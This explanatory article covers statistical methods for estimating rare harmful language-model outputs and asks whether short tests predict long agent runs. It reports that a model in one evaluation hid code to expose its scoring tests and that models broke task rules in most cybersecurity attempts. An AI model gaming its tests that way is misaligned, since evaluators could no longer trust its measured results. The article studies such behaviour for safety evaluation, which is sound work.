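# Rare outputs of language models and whether short-context tests predict long-context behaviour

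## What counts as a rare output, and why tests are shorter than use

A rare output of a language model is an answer or an action whose probability is too low for it to appear reliably in a test of ordinary size. Language models are programs that continue text. They can answer questions, write code and, where other software allows it, run commands and edit files. Before releasing a model, developers test it for behaviour that should not occur, such as giving instructions for making a poison or deleting a user's files. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the usual size of such a test at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions of queries a day. Test inputs also tend to be short, many of them a single sentence, whereas a model halfway through a large programming job may have hundreds of pages of earlier text before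 it. Statistical theory helps considerably in predicting behaviour over many more queries than were tested, but it helps much less in predicting behaviour on longer inputs.

### Basic terms

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words, and it produces one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal one time and compliance another. The model's context is the text it has to work from at that step, which can include instructions, the conversation so far and documents. Context length is the number of tokens in the context, and the context window is the largest context length the model accepts.

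An agent is a language model inside a program that executes the commands the model writes. The program adds the result of each command to the context, and the model then writes its next command. A run is one complete attempt at a task, including all its messages, tool calls and tool results.

To count how often a behaviour occurs, researchers need a judge, a model or rule that decides whether an output shows the behaviour. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a judge model that scores each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count an answer as harmful if it scores at least 0.75. The measured rate of harmful answers depends on this cut-off.

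Elicitation means getting a model to show a behaviour or ability it has, by choosing inputs, sampling repeatedly or searching. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled response to it shows the target behaviour. It can be small without being zero. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, 313 harmful requests with no trick to get round its training. When they took only the model's most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they drew 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% produced at least one.

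An output can also be rare because the input that triggers it is rare, even if the model produces that output almost every time it gets the input. To find such outputs, testers have to try more prompts rather than sample more answers to the same ones.

### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose a tester runs *n* independent trials and the behaviour never appears. If its true probability is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. A thousand trials without the behaviour therefore give an upper bound of about 0.3%. At that rate, the behaviour would occur about 3,000 times in a million uses.

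The same expression gives the risk in use. At probability *p* per use, the chance of at least one event in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million and there are a million uses, the chance is about 63%. Angell and colleagues work through this case in a footnote and approximate the answer by *np*, which is 1, but this is strictly the expected number of events. A service with a million queries a day would produce one harmful output a day on average. It would produce at least one on about 63% of days, and two or three on some of them. A test of 1,000 prompts would have only a 0.1% chance of detecting the same behaviour.

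Real queries differ in their elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues use a more general form: one minus the product of (1 − *p*ᵢ) over all the queries, where *p*ᵢ is the elicitation probability of query *i*. (The largest *p*ᵢ also tends to grow with the number of queries, which is what makes forecasting possible.)

A rate also needs a unit, such as per step or per run. If each step of an agent's run has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful action, a run of 200 steps has a chance of about 0.02%, or one run in 5,000. This calculation assumes that the per-step hazard (the probability of a harmful action at a given step, given none before it) is the same at step 200 as at step 1, and that assumption needs evidence.

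The 3/*n* bound holds only for inputs of the kind the tester drew. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and queries in use come from the same distribution, and they name a shift between the two as a separate way for a test to miss failures. A thousand one-sentence prompts without a failure bound the failure rate on one-sentence prompts, but no number of such prompts would bound the rate for a model that is 200,000 tokens into a run.

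### Three meanings of "length"

Researchers use "length" for the number of tokens in the context, for the number of turns or actions, and for the duration of the task. An interaction can easily be long by one of these measures and short by another. Someone who pastes a whole book into a chat creates a very long context in a single turn. An agent can take hundreds of actions with a modest context if its program replaces old messages with a summary.

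Duration is the most ambiguous of the three, because it can mean a human's time or the machine's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures it in human time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. This is different from how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR also doesn't count a search for a few facts in ten million words as a long task, since it could be split among many workers, though the same search would be about the longest kind of task if measured by context length.

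Studies that estimate or forecast rare outputs mostly keep the input short and vary the number of samples or queries. Experiments that fill the context with examples, or add padding (text that lengthens a prompt without changing the request), vary the number of tokens. Laying out the examples as a conversation also adds turns. In simulated agent runs, researchers usually vary the number of steps, and tokens accumulate with each step. METR varies the duration of the task. Reports from use cover whatever mix of tokens, turns and steps the users happened to produce.

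Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, had agents repair faults in real software and found that failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones. They leave open whether the longer context confused the model or the harder faults simply took more work, and a study of finished runs cannot easily separate these explanations. Researchers can separate them by padding the context with extra text while keeping the request fixed, but no real user would have produced the resulting context.

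### How long tests are, and how long use is

Angell and colleagues took their 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether models refuse harmful requests. A typical request is a single sentence, about twenty tokens long, asking how to write an email that tricks people into giving away their banking details.

Even tests with agents can be fairly short. The bug-fixing runs that Raju and colleagues recorded mostly stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, which they describe as clearly not long by current standards. They cite LongCodeBench, a 2025 coding benchmark built for context windows of one million tokens. Raju and colleagues also used models that were not the strongest of 2026, and each task involved a single fault in an existing program.

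Language models are being used for longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Over the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users had three or more agents working at once at some point each week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, within the company, agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian trade-press account of the same report, says that agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. This comes to more than 45 hours of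 work a day, which was possible only because most researchers ran several agents at once.

These figures measure hours and tasks, and they cannot be reliably converted into context length, because an eight-hour task may leave an agent with a full context window or with a short summary of what it has done. But they show that the number of runs and the size of the tasks are both growing, so a developer who tests with single sentences is falling behind on both.

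### Why tests stay short

Tests are shorter than use partly because long runs are expensive. To show that an output occurs at a rate of at most one in a million, a tester needs three million trials in which it does not appear. This is feasible with one-sentence prompts and small models. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests, or 3.13 million answers, from each of five models. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark announced in November 2026, tests agents on difficult work in fields such as chip design, law and finance, and the best model scores 12%. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (Tamindir, 2026), a Turkish news report on the benchmark, gives a limit of eight hours per task and an average cost per task of about $16 to $54 for the three leading models. At those prices, three million runs of a single model would cost roughly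 $49 million to $162 million.

Nobody tests long tasks at anything like that scale. METR makes six runs per task, about 1,000 in all, and needs at least one to two weeks for a full evaluation. If a behaviour never appeared in those runs, the 3/*n* bound would be 0.3% per run. Even that is optimistic, because six runs at the same task are not six independent draws from the work people give to agents. When METR (2026) checked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release, it had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. It tested what the model could do and did not try to assess whether it had particular alignment properties.

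Long runs are also hard to judge. A judge of short answers has only one request and one reply to assess, so a program can score millions of them. In a long run, the harmful act may be one command among hundreds, and whether it was harmful may depend on what the user permitted much earlier. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. Even so, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating. In some runs, the model had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests METR would use to score it. This behaviour was common, and METR detected more of it than in any public model it had tested with the same agent program. Rare behaviour requires a far more accurate judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless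 output in a thousand will raise about 1,000 false alarms in a million outputs, and a one-in-a-million event would have to be found among them.

Long tasks are also hard to find. METR's (2026) Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January, has 228 tasks. Only 31 of them should take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further METR update, whose title ends "getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying an account in *MIT Technology Review*.

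Even with more tasks of this kind, tests would still differ from real use. METR makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both people and agents, and it notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with an existing codebase. This is the material that fills long contexts in practice, and much of it is private.

Failure rates are hard to measure accurately even at one in a hundred. METR does not publish a 99% time horizon because it would need many more tasks to measure it accurately, and they would have to be very short. The failures in that case are ordinary failures to finish the work, and they are ten thousand times more common than a one-in-a-million event.

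### The question of transfer

A rate or ranking transfers across lengths if it is measured at one context length and holds at another. A rate transfers if, for example, a harmful action that occurs once in 100,000 short queries is about as frequent per response when the context has grown to 300,000 tokens. A ranking transfers if the model that was safer on short inputs is still safer on long ones. This is a weaker requirement, because every model could become ten times worse at long lengths without changing their order. A ranking might be enough for a buyer choosing between two models, but a developer deciding whether to release one needs the rate.

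Neither assumption is safe. Angell and colleagues found that a ranking can change even when context length doesn't. With fewer samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed once the researchers had drawn about 1,000 answers per request. Their evidence, like that of Jones and colleagues, concerns rare outputs in short contexts. Evidence on long runs mostly concerns common outcomes, such as whether the agent finished the task or cheated. Tamindir reports that in the cybersecurity part of GDPx's alignment tests, models broke at least one rule of the task in 196 of 200 attempts. Two hundred attempts are enough to measure a rate of 98%, but if the models had broken no rules, the upper bound on the rate would still have been 1.5%.

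## Estimating very small probabilities in small models

Naive sampling, which means drawing ordinary samples and counting how often an output appears, needs tens of millions of samples to tell a rate of one in ten million from one in ten billion. Researchers have looked for methods that need far fewer. They have worked with very small models and very short texts, where brute-force sampling takes little enough compute to check the estimates, so all of their evidence concerns rare outputs in short contexts.

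### A problem with a checkable answer

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, start with a target token and a formal distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible input. The model reads an input drawn from this distribution, computes a score called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and outputs the token with the highest logit. Wu and Hilton estimate the probability that this output is the target token.

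Because the model always outputs its top choice, the only randomness is in which input it receives. This differs from elicitation probability, where the query is fixed and the answer is sampled at random. Inputs that almost never occur at random still matter, because the inputs in use can shift. For example, someone could discover a string that triggers a bad output and enter it on purpose.

The experiments use three transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two and four layers. Their inputs come from eight distributions. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, several produce fragments of Python code, and others produce English words, Spanish tokens or somebody screaming in capital letters. Another follows the simple pattern "A for American R for Return" and ends where a word starting with a given letter should come next. The inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long,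 or about a sentence or two at most. Wu and Hilton draw the token at each position independently, so the "English" inputs are common words in no sensible order.

To get the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution through each model. They chose 256 targets at random from the tokens with true probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, or used all of them in the two cases where there were fewer than 256. Each estimation method had a budget of roughly 2^16 (65,536) model calls. With that budget, naive sampling would average two-thirds of a hit for the most common targets and almost none for the rest.

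### Searching for triggering inputs and reweighting

Importance sampling draws from a changed distribution in which the rare event is common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs the target exactly when a certain word comes first, which happens in one input in a million. A tester could change the distribution so that the word comes first half the time. About 500 of 1,000 inputs would then trigger the output. Each of these is weighted by the ratio of its original probability to its new one, which is 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million. Adding up the 500 weights and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct probability, one in a million, from a thousand samples, where ordinary sampling would need several million.

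Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of input *x* under the original distribution and *q*(*x*) its probability under the changed one. The estimate is the average, over samples from *q*, of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) for inputs that trigger the output and zero for inputs that don't. Its expected value is the true probability as long as *q* gives every triggering input a nonzero probability. With a poor *q*, nearly all the samples contribute zero and a few contribute very large values, so most of the effort goes into choosing *q*.

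Wu and Hilton's simpler method is Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS). It uses the gradient of the target's logit to approximate how much that logit would change if a different token stood at a given position. Averaging this over a batch of inputs gives every vocabulary token a score at every position, and ITGIS then samples each position's high-scoring tokens more often. The scores depend on the inputs in the batch, and the next batch depends on the scores, so ITGIS starts with all scores at zero and refines them over 256 batches of 256 inputs. The final answer is the average of the importance sampling estimates from all the batches.

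ITGIS treats every position separately, so it can miss combinations. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same, no single token at either position looks especially promising. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) deals with this by scoring whole inputs. Its changed distribution is

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · exp(*M*ₜ(*x*)/*T*),

where *M*ₜ(*x*) is the target's logit on input *x* and *T* is a setting that controls how strongly the method favours high logits. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through the space of inputs. At each step it picks a position at random, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule which ensures that, in the long run, the walk visits inputs in proportion to *q*. It discards the early part of the walk, before the walk has settled, and reweights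 the rest. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that break a model's safety training. They point out that any method of searching for bad inputs can become an estimator in this way, provided one can compute the weights.

### Extrapolating from activations

Both methods need to find real inputs that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton also wanted a method that would work when such inputs are too hard to find. Their extreme example is a model that turns its input into a scrambled code called a SHA-256 hash. SHA-256 is designed to make it computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

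Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Just before producing its logits, each of these models has reduced the input to a list of 512 numbers, and a fixed calculation turns that list into the logits. QLD collects the lists for 65,536 ordinary inputs and transforms them so that the 512 numbers are uncorrelated and equally variable (whitening). It then finds the shortest path from the average activation to a point where the model would output the target, and splits every list into a part *a* along the direction of that path and a remainder *b*.

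The method then pairs the *a* from each input with the *b* from every other input, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the fraction of these for which the target is the model's top output. Sorting the values of *a* lets the method count them without checking every pair.

If the output requires both a moderately unusual *a* and a moderately unusual *b*, QLD needs around 1/√*p* samples to get a positive estimate, while naive sampling needs around 1/*p*. For a probability of 10^-8, this is 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. If the output depends on *a* alone, the recombination gains nothing. QLD also assumes that *a* and *b* are independent, but whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.

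### Results in 2024

Wu and Hilton graded the methods with the Itakura–Saito loss, *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1, where *p* is now the true probability and *q* the estimate. The loss depends only on the ratio *p*/*q*, so a tenfold error gives the same loss at 10^-9 as at 10^-5. Underestimates give larger losses than overestimates, with a loss of about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and about 1.4 for one ten times too high. The average losses over the eight distributions were as follows, with lower values better.

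| Model | Best constant guess | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for naive sampling, which would return zero for almost every target. Importance sampling performed best on average at every model size, with ITGIS ahead in the smallest model and MHIS ahead in the largest. Wu and Hilton attribute this shift to larger models being less linear and responding more to combinations of tokens, which only MHIS takes into account. Results varied widely between distributions. In the four-layer model, MHIS did better on the "A for American" pattern, scoring 0.55 against 2.30 for ITGIS, but ITGIS did better on Spanish.

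Even the best method, with a loss of 1.48, was not very precise. Overestimating every target by a factor of about eleven, or underestimating every target by a factor of nearly four, would give the same loss. The Itakura–Saito loss is undefined for an estimate of zero, and many estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a fitted curve before scoring them. This helped the methods, because they fitted the curve to the true probabilities, which a tester with a real problem wouldn't have.

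QLD improved when they gave it many more samples, but its loss levelled off above that of importance sampling. More samples would have removed error due to noise, so they attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption. They remained interested in this kind of method because a developer might train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. Training against an estimate based on activations might also reduce the probability of bad outputs whose triggers nobody has found.

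### Splitting one rare event into several common ones

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, took over the same models, input distributions and true probabilities, and replaced QLD's recombination with adaptive multilevel splitting, a technique from statistical physics. It reaches a rare event through a series of intermediate levels, each fairly likely once the one before it has been reached. The probability of the event is the product of these conditional probabilities:

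P(event) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(event | last level).

If there are six steps and one sample in ten passes each step, the event has probability 0.1^6, or 10^-6. Direct sampling would need millions of samples to measure that. With splitting, a few hundred samples per step are enough to estimate each one-in-ten chance reasonably well, and multiplying the six estimates gives the probability of the event.

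The levels need a measure of progress towards the event, and Parulekar and Liu use the margin between the target's logit and the highest logit of any other token. The margin is usually well below zero, and the model outputs the target when the margin rises above zero. Their method, GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and sets the first threshold so that about 40% of them lie above it. It discards the rest and copies survivors at random until there are 2,000 again. The copies are identical at first, so the method moves each one with 900 small random steps. It rejects any step that falls below the threshold and steers the others towards activations that are plausible for the input distribution. Then it sets a higher threshold and repeats the process. If 40% survive each level, reaching a probability of 10^-6 takes about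 15 levels, and reaching 10^-9 takes about 23.

The method's main approximation is how it defines "plausible" for the random steps. Parulekar and Liu fit a statistical distribution to 65,536 real activations and sample from it. In its ideal form, multilevel splitting is unbiased for the distribution it samples from, but here that distribution is only a model of the real one, so some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

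Working with activations avoids a failure that affects ITGIS and MHIS. Text is discrete, so a search can change an input only by swapping whole tokens, and for the rarest targets it often finds no triggering input within its budget. Every sample then contributes zero, so the final estimate is zero. This shows only that the search failed, but a tester might mistake it for evidence of safety. Activations can change by tiny amounts, so a method that works with them can keep moving closer to the target.

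### Which errors cost more

QLD rarely returns zero, but Parulekar and Liu found that it systematically overestimates probabilities, most of all for the rarest targets. The independence assumption could produce errors in either direction. Suppose *a* and *b* are each extreme in one input in a thousand. Under independence, both are extreme in one input in a million. That is an overestimate if they are never extreme together, and a thousandfold underestimate if they always are. Language model activations contain a few dimensions with very large values, and this structure can survive whitening. In these models, the resulting errors were mostly overestimates.

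Whether this counts against QLD depends on how costly an overestimate is. Parulekar and Liu score the methods with a loss that has an adjustable setting, α, and stays finite when an estimate is zero. At α = 1.5, estimates that are too high or too low by the same factor cost almost exactly the same, and a tenfold error in either direction costs about 3. At α = 2, the loss is essentially the one Wu and Hilton used, and underestimates cost more. The averages, rounded, were these:

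| Model | α | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer | 2 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalised equally, splitting does better than QLD in two of the models and about the same in the third. When underestimates are penalised more, QLD does better in all three. Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from target to target, and a few are very large underestimates. At α = 2, an estimate 100,000 times too low incurs a penalty of nearly 100,000, so one such target among 256 adds about 390 to the average. QLD tends to overestimate, so it avoids most of these penalties. A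 developer who wants to be sure of not missing a catastrophic behaviour might therefore reasonably prefer QLD, even though it is less accurate on average. Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long per target.

The two importance sampling methods, which performed best in 2024, are now far behind, mainly because Parulekar and Liu score the zeros directly, without a curve fitted to the true answers. The size of the gap depends partly on the finite penalty they chose for a zero. They also corrected an error in the published code for QLD. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in the same routine and didn't expect them to affect the results, but the corrected version performs better than the one they reported.

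The "true" probabilities are also uncertain, because they are estimated from 4.3 billion samples. A target with probability 10^-9 should appear only about four times, which gives a standard error of about 48%. At 10^-7 the error is under 5%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the targets with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD under equal penalties. Splitting does better on the rarer targets. It had the lower loss in all three models on targets that appeared between 50 and 200 times, which is often enough for a fairly reliable true value. On targets that appeared at least 2,000 times, QLD was better in the two larger models.

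Repeated runs of splitting can give similar estimates that are all wrong by orders of magnitude, which is a problem for anyone without true values to check against. Parulekar and Liu ran splitting five times on each of 264 targets. Even in the worst combination of model and distribution, the median variation between runs was only about 25%. The errors across targets were far larger, with typical spreads of between 5-fold and more than 1,000-fold.

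They traced the worst cases, which mostly involved hexadecimal strings, to the distribution they had fitted to the activations. With a normal distribution, which makes extreme values very unlikely, the estimates for 11 of 12 hexadecimal targets in the two-layer model were at least 1,000 times too low. With the heavier-tailed distribution they had adopted, only one estimate was that low, and with a still heavier tail none were. Changing the distribution made little difference for English words or Python code. Without the true values, choosing a distribution would have been hard.

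### Rare completions instead of rare inputs

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studies rare completions of a fixed prompt. It uses TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters trained on simple children's stories. The prompt has 16 tokens and begins a story about a rhinoceros in a big forest. The model continues it for 100 tokens, sampling each from its predicted probabilities, so the context never exceeds 116 tokens.

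They measure two properties of the text, which they call observables. One is the automated readability index, which uses characters per word and words per sentence to estimate the reading age a text requires. A model trained on children's stories should rarely write anything difficult to read, so a high index serves as a harmless stand-in for unwanted behaviour. The other is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole completion, which shows how often that probability is extremely high or low.

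To reach the extremes, they use importance sampling with a tilted distribution:

*p*_λ(*x*) ∝ exp(−λφ(*x*)) · *p*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the model's ordinary probability for completion *x*, φ(*x*) is the observable and λ sets the strength and direction of the tilt. A negative λ favours high values. With λ = −0.5, for example, a completion with a readability index of 15 gains a factor of e^5, or about 148, over one with an index of 5. The model's own probabilities still count, so the samples remain text that the model could write.

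Dorman and colleagues sample from the tilted distribution by transition path sampling, a method that chemists and physicists developed for simulating rare molecular events. The method takes a completion, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. If the new version has a more extreme value in the desired direction, the method keeps it. Otherwise it keeps it with probability exp(−λ(φ_new − φ_old)), which shrinks as the new value gets closer to ordinary values. They increase the tilt gradually through ten settings in each direction, with 40,000 steps at each, so that every stage starts from text close to the kind it should sample.

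The last step is to combine the samples from all the settings with 200,000 ordinary ones and reweight them to undo the tilt. The weights include an unknown normalising constant for each setting. The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio finds all these constants together by requiring samples from different settings to give consistent estimates of the underlying distribution. This works only if neighbouring settings produce overlapping ranges of text.

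For comparison, the researchers drew about 4.2 million ordinary completions, using roughly as many generated tokens as the tilted sampling. Ordinary sampling left many of the extreme ranges empty, while the tilted samples covered them and gave estimates orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could reach. Some of the text that scored as hardest to read was unsophisticated. In one completion, the model repeats "ru" dozens of times after a character called "Trurururu" appears, which makes a very long word and so a high readability index. The model gave such text a high probability, although nothing like it appears in the training stories.

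There are no brute-force values for the extremes, so the error analysis must rely on internal checks. Dorman and colleagues discard the first tenth of each sequence of samples and drop any setting where parallel sequences haven't converged to the same distribution. They then resample the remaining sequences to obtain 96% confidence intervals, which are much narrower in the extremes than those from ordinary sampling. They also compare the full results with those from half as many steps. Some estimates in the far extremes change by nearly their own size, so they treat these as probably right only to the order of magnitude. Longer sequences would help more than additional ones, because additional sequences reduce the random error but not the bias from starting too far away.

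Tilting would be harder to apply to safety than to readability. It needs a score that varies by degrees, but whether an answer is harmful is usually a yes-or-no judgement. If almost every completion scores zero, the score can't guide the sampler towards harmful ones. Dorman and colleagues suggest tilting towards something that varies smoothly and goes along with harm, such as the number of suspicious words. Parulekar and Liu avoid the problem because the logit margin naturally measures how close a single token is to having the highest logit, but a harmful plan spread over several paragraphs has no equally obvious margin.

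### From small models to large ones

A developer of a large model could use some of these techniques more easily than others. ITGIS and MHIS require access to the model's gradients, and QLD and splitting require access to its activations, but the method of Dorman and colleagues needs only completions. They estimate that their histograms took on the order of a billion tokens, which Google's Gemini models would process in a few seconds at the rate Google reports. However, that figure is for one prompt of 16 tokens, and rewriting the end of a completion explores it less effectively as the text grows. For full-size models, Angell and colleagues use a steered copy of the model to generate the harmful answers and then reweight them.

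No one has shown that the accuracy measured in these small models carries over to larger ones. Parulekar and Liu say it is untested whether their method's errors, or the distribution they fit to activations, would look the same at modern scale. Wu and Hilton call their own use of single-token outputs unrealistic, since a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out. The behaviour people worry about involves long stretches of text or actions in the world. Wu and Hilton suggest using a judge to define such events, for example by prompting another model to check whether code contains bugs and counting the cases where it outputs "yes".

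They also suggest replacing the independent tokens with text written by a separate generative model. Long contexts would require a change like this, because each command in an agent's run depends on the results of earlier ones, and 200,000 tokens drawn independently would not resemble such a run. The brute-force check would also become impractical, because 4.3 billion inputs of that length would contain about 860 trillion tokens, close to what Google reports processing in a month.

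## Estimating and forecasting rare behaviour in full-size models

Checking an estimate of a very small probability would take billions of test runs, which is impractical for the models people use every day. Researchers can still estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a given request, and they can use a few hundred requests to forecast how risky the worst of many thousands will be. Nearly all of this work concerns rare outputs in short contexts, usually one question and one answer.

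### Three ways to state the risk

A query's elicitation probability measures how likely the behaviour is, which a single answer cannot show. Jones and colleagues use this probability to define three measures of risk. Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among *n* queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5, so it counts only queries that routinely produce the behaviour. Aggregate risk is the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once when the model answers each of the *n* queries once.

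The measures can differ widely. If each of 10,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and the behaviour frequency is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one query has a probability of 0.9 and the rest have zero, the worst-query risk and the aggregate risk are both 90%. A developer could fix the second model by blocking one prompt, but doing so would barely reduce the first model's aggregate risk.

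Much of the risk tends to come from the riskiest queries, so Jones and colleagues forecast *Q*(*n*), where one query in *n* has an elicitation probability of *Q*(*n*) or higher. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries gives direct estimates only up to about *n* = 1,000, and they have to extrapolate to larger *n*.

### Fitting a line to the ten riskiest queries

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample and how they grow with sample size. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, and apply it to a transformed probability that they call the elicitation score:

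ψ = −log(−log *p*),

where *p* is the elicitation probability and the logarithms are natural. The score rises with *p* and has no upper or lower limit, so extrapolating it can never produce a probability above 1. If the scores have a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ, written *S*(ψ), is close to a straight line for high scores:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* by ordinary least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. In a set of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest. To forecast the score for *n* queries, they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score, which gives −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. They then convert this score back into a probability. Along the fitted line, every tenfold increase in *n* divides −log *p* by the same factor.

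Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^-6 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^-4. Then −log *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5, and the line extends as follows.

| Number of queries | −log *p* of the worst | Score ψ | Probability *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
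| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.065 |

No query in the evaluation produces the behaviour more than once in 10,000 attempts, but the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce it about once in 60. The same line gives the other two measures. It reaches a probability of 0.1 at about 2.6 million queries, so the behaviour frequency at that threshold is about one in 2.6 million. Adding up its values for the riskiest of 100,000 queries gives an aggregate risk of roughly 10%, several times that of the worst query alone.

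Small chance differences in the sample can change these forecasts a lot. If the worst of the 1,000 queries had had a probability of 10^-5, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about 0.0003, or 50 times lower. A fit to ten points varies less from sample to sample than this two-point example, but all ten points come from the extreme end of one random sample.

Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with model training. When developers train language models with more computing power, the models' prediction error falls along a predictable curve. Jones and colleagues suggest that drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, and might follow a similar curve. This is a reason to try the method, but whether the scores fall on a line has to be tested.

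### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main test, Jones and colleagues used requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. A version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers removed any that already contained the key word of the answer. They put the queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both (the text predictors that are later trained into assistants). In most of the tests, the target behaviour was one fixed sentence giving a relevant fact. The researchers could compute the exact probability of such a sentence from the model's token probabilities in a single pass, without sampling.

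They then split the queries at random into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and forecast the worst-query risk in each deployment set. They measured the error as the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the true value. The average error was 1.7, or a factor of about 50. For comparison, they used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set. Its average error was 2.4, or a factor of about 250.

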